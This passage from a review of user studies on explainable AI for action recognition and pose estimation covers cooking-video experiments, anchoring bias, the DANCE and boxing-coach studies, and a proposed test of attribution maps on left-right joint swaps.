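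An explanation from the probabilistic model can accurately describe how the system got from labels to an answer, but it can't show why the network assigned the labels. If the network had mistaken a bright plate for an orange, participants would have seen a high score for "orange" and no sign of the cause. The experiment shows how people use time segments and named objects, so its results may not hold for attribution maps over pixels. Most action recognisers also lack this second layer, so developers would have to build one to offer these explanations.

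Accurate explanations improved people's answers without measurably improving their understanding of the system. After the main task, the three groups that had seen the system's answers predicted what it would answer to 20 new questions. The groups didn't differ significantly in how accurately they predicted its answers or in how often they thought it was right. The researchers suspect that people had seen too few wrong answers to learn when the system fails.

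### First impressions

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which students freely explored a similar system. They searched 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff followed nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the system recognised well, four involved things it often missed or confused, and one tested whether the students were paying attention. About half of the students started with the rules that showed the system's strengths, and the others started with those that showed its weaknesses. Within each order, about half saw explanations. The researchers recruited 116 students and analysed data from 110, in groups of 26 to 29.

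Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors, and the order accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in errors. They also underestimated the system's accuracy on the things it recognised well. Explanations had no significant effect on errors or time, but students who had them needed fewer searches per rule.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that early success makes people rely too much on a system. Students who saw the system's strengths first did report using the explanations more, which supports this conclusion. But the number of searches per rule didn't differ significantly between the two orders, so it doesn't clearly show that either group checked less. Students who saw the weaknesses first also faced the hard rules earlier, and may have done better simply because they were still fresh.

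Afterwards, the students predicted whether the system would count a frame as a match for a search. They were right 59.9 per cent of the time with explanations and 60.1 per cent without, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a difference of about five percentage points but probably not a much larger one. Students with explanations were nevertheless more confident in their predictions, and this effect was clearest among those who had seen the system's weaknesses first.

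*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) is the journal version and reports on the same 110 students, so it adds no independent evidence. It suggests that the 2020 experiment found no difference in understanding mainly because participants couldn't explore the system freely. However, the students could explore it, and explanations still didn't improve their predictions. The students used the marked video segments more than the scores and lists, and rated the segments more helpful. This fits the idea that such explanations mainly help people search.

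### What people prefer

DANCE is an action recogniser that computes its class scores from skeleton, object and scene concepts. Its user study measured opinions rather than performance. Participants saw a video with two explanations, one from DANCE and the other from a model with concepts written by GPT-4o, a model with expert-defined attributes, or VTCD, which highlights regions in space and time. Lee and colleagues asked which explanation "helps you better understand why the model predicted the action". In each of the three comparisons, more than 70 per cent of answers favoured DANCE.

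The question was about understanding, but the answers record which explanation participants felt they understood better. No participant had to predict what the model would do with another video or detect a mistake. Lee and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that DANCE's explanations are more faithful, which participants had no way of judging. The difference between feeling and demonstrating understanding matters because, in the 2021 cooking experiment, explanations made students more confident without making their predictions more accurate.

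In another part of the study, participants saw a motion concept next to the six clips that activated it most strongly, and rated how well they matched on a scale from 1 to 5. DANCE's skeletons averaged 4.3, expert-defined attributes 3.4 and GPT-4o's phrases 2.3. This is good evidence that people can recognise the movements the skeletons represent. But a concept would still get a high rating if the model detected a tennis swing partly from the court, because the six clips would still show tennis swings.

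Preference results from other kinds of activity recognition have the same limit. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) used household sensors instead of video, and people preferred a written explanation to a bare activity label in 84 per cent of the scenarios. Some types of explanation raised their confidence in the system and others lowered it, but a change in confidence is useful only if it reflects how accurate the system is.

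### Boxing coaches and joint-level explanations

Coaches need explanations that identify which part of a movement to correct. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Profiling with Attributable Reasoning (SPAR)*, interviewed six boxing coaches about a system that classifies each punch as expert or novice. Instead of a camera, the system uses eight motion sensors in the boxer's clothing and pressure sensors in the shoes. Software fits a skeleton to the sensor readings and computes 22 joint angles over time. The classifier therefore receives much the same kind of data as a skeleton-based action recogniser, and its explanations also refer to joints. Camera-based pose estimation can miss hidden limbs or swap left and right. The sensors avoid these problems, but they can drift or lose their connection.

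The coaches saw recorded punches with three explanations:

| Explanation | How the system produces it |
|---|---|
| Joint attribution | Swaps one joint's movement with that from another punch by the same boxer, and measures the change in the "expert" probability |
| Counterfactual | Replaces the legs, trunk or arms with those from a similar expert punch, and names the region that raises the probability most |
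| Written account | A language model turns the other two results into a short paragraph |

All six coaches said they would use the counterfactual most, because it gives them one thing to correct when they have 15 to 30 people in a class. The four who teach group classes had no use for joint attributions there, but the two who analyse technique would use them to check their own view of a punch. The coaches also wanted the attributions to show whether a joint counts for or against "expert". Every coach saw the written account as something for the boxer to take home. Two trusted the feedback because they could trace it to the joints and the region it was based on.

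These answers came from 25- to 30-minute interviews without a comparison group, and they show what coaches expect to find useful. Khan and colleagues asked the coaches whether they would have noticed the same fault themselves, but the published themes don't include how often the coaches agreed with the system. No boxer trained with the feedback, so its effect on technique is unknown.

The single correction that coaches liked can also hide how close the alternatives were. For one novice, replacing the trunk raised the "expert" probability by 0.419 and replacing the legs raised it by 0.406, yet the system reports only the trunk as the main fault. For nine of the twelve novices, the joint with the highest attribution lay outside the region that the counterfactual identified. Khan and colleagues respond that the two explanations measure different things, because a joint can strongly influence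 the classifier without being the part that most needs correcting. The distinction is fair, but a coach who sees both explanations has to understand it.

A more basic risk is that the classifier is wrong about a boxer. The study included only five experts. A classifier trained on the other participants gave one expert's punches an average "expert" probability of 0.41, the same as the average novice. A coach who followed its advice for a boxer with a similar style might change a technique that works.

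### What a study of pose estimation would have to measure

None of these studies tested explanations of a model that locates joints in an image. The evidence for PoseIG described earlier comes from altering pixels and retraining models, and that for XPose comes from measuring changes in accuracy. So it is still unclear whether such explanations help people find a pose model's mistakes.

Left-right swaps would make a good test. When a model places the left knee on the right one, the mistake is easy to miss because the predicted point still lies on a real knee. Participants could see a photograph with the predicted skeleton and decide whether the left and right joints are correct before they see the true pose. One group would also get attribution maps, and another would get maps from a different photograph, as in the 2020 cooking experiment. A third group without maps is essential, because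 people can spot many errors from the skeleton alone.

The maps might not help, because He and colleagues found that in swaps, much of the attribution lies around the wrong joint. A participant would see a bright knee under the predicted point, which is also what a correct prediction often looks like. PoseIG's usual target uses the joint's true position, so the map could also reveal the answer. The researchers would need a target based only on the model's prediction.

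They would also have to report results for correct and swapped predictions separately. Suppose 20 of 40 photographs have swapped predictions. A group without maps detects 15 swaps and raises 5 false alarms, while a group with maps detects 18 and raises 8. The second group finds more swaps, but both groups are right about 30 photographs, so the maps would have made people more likely to report a swap without making them more accurate overall.

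Swaps test whether people notice a mistake, but a user may also need to predict what the model will do. Participants could mark where they expect the model to place the left ankle if the right leg is covered, and the researchers could measure the distance from each mark to the model's new prediction. They should also measure this distance for a guess that the predicted ankle position stays the same.

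The two hand models that He and colleagues trained, one with crop noise and one without, locate knuckles about equally well in ordinary pictures, but the one trained without the noise relies on the black borders. Because this difference is known, researchers could test the models' explanation maps by showing people both models' maps for ordinary pictures and asking which model will fail when the crop changes.
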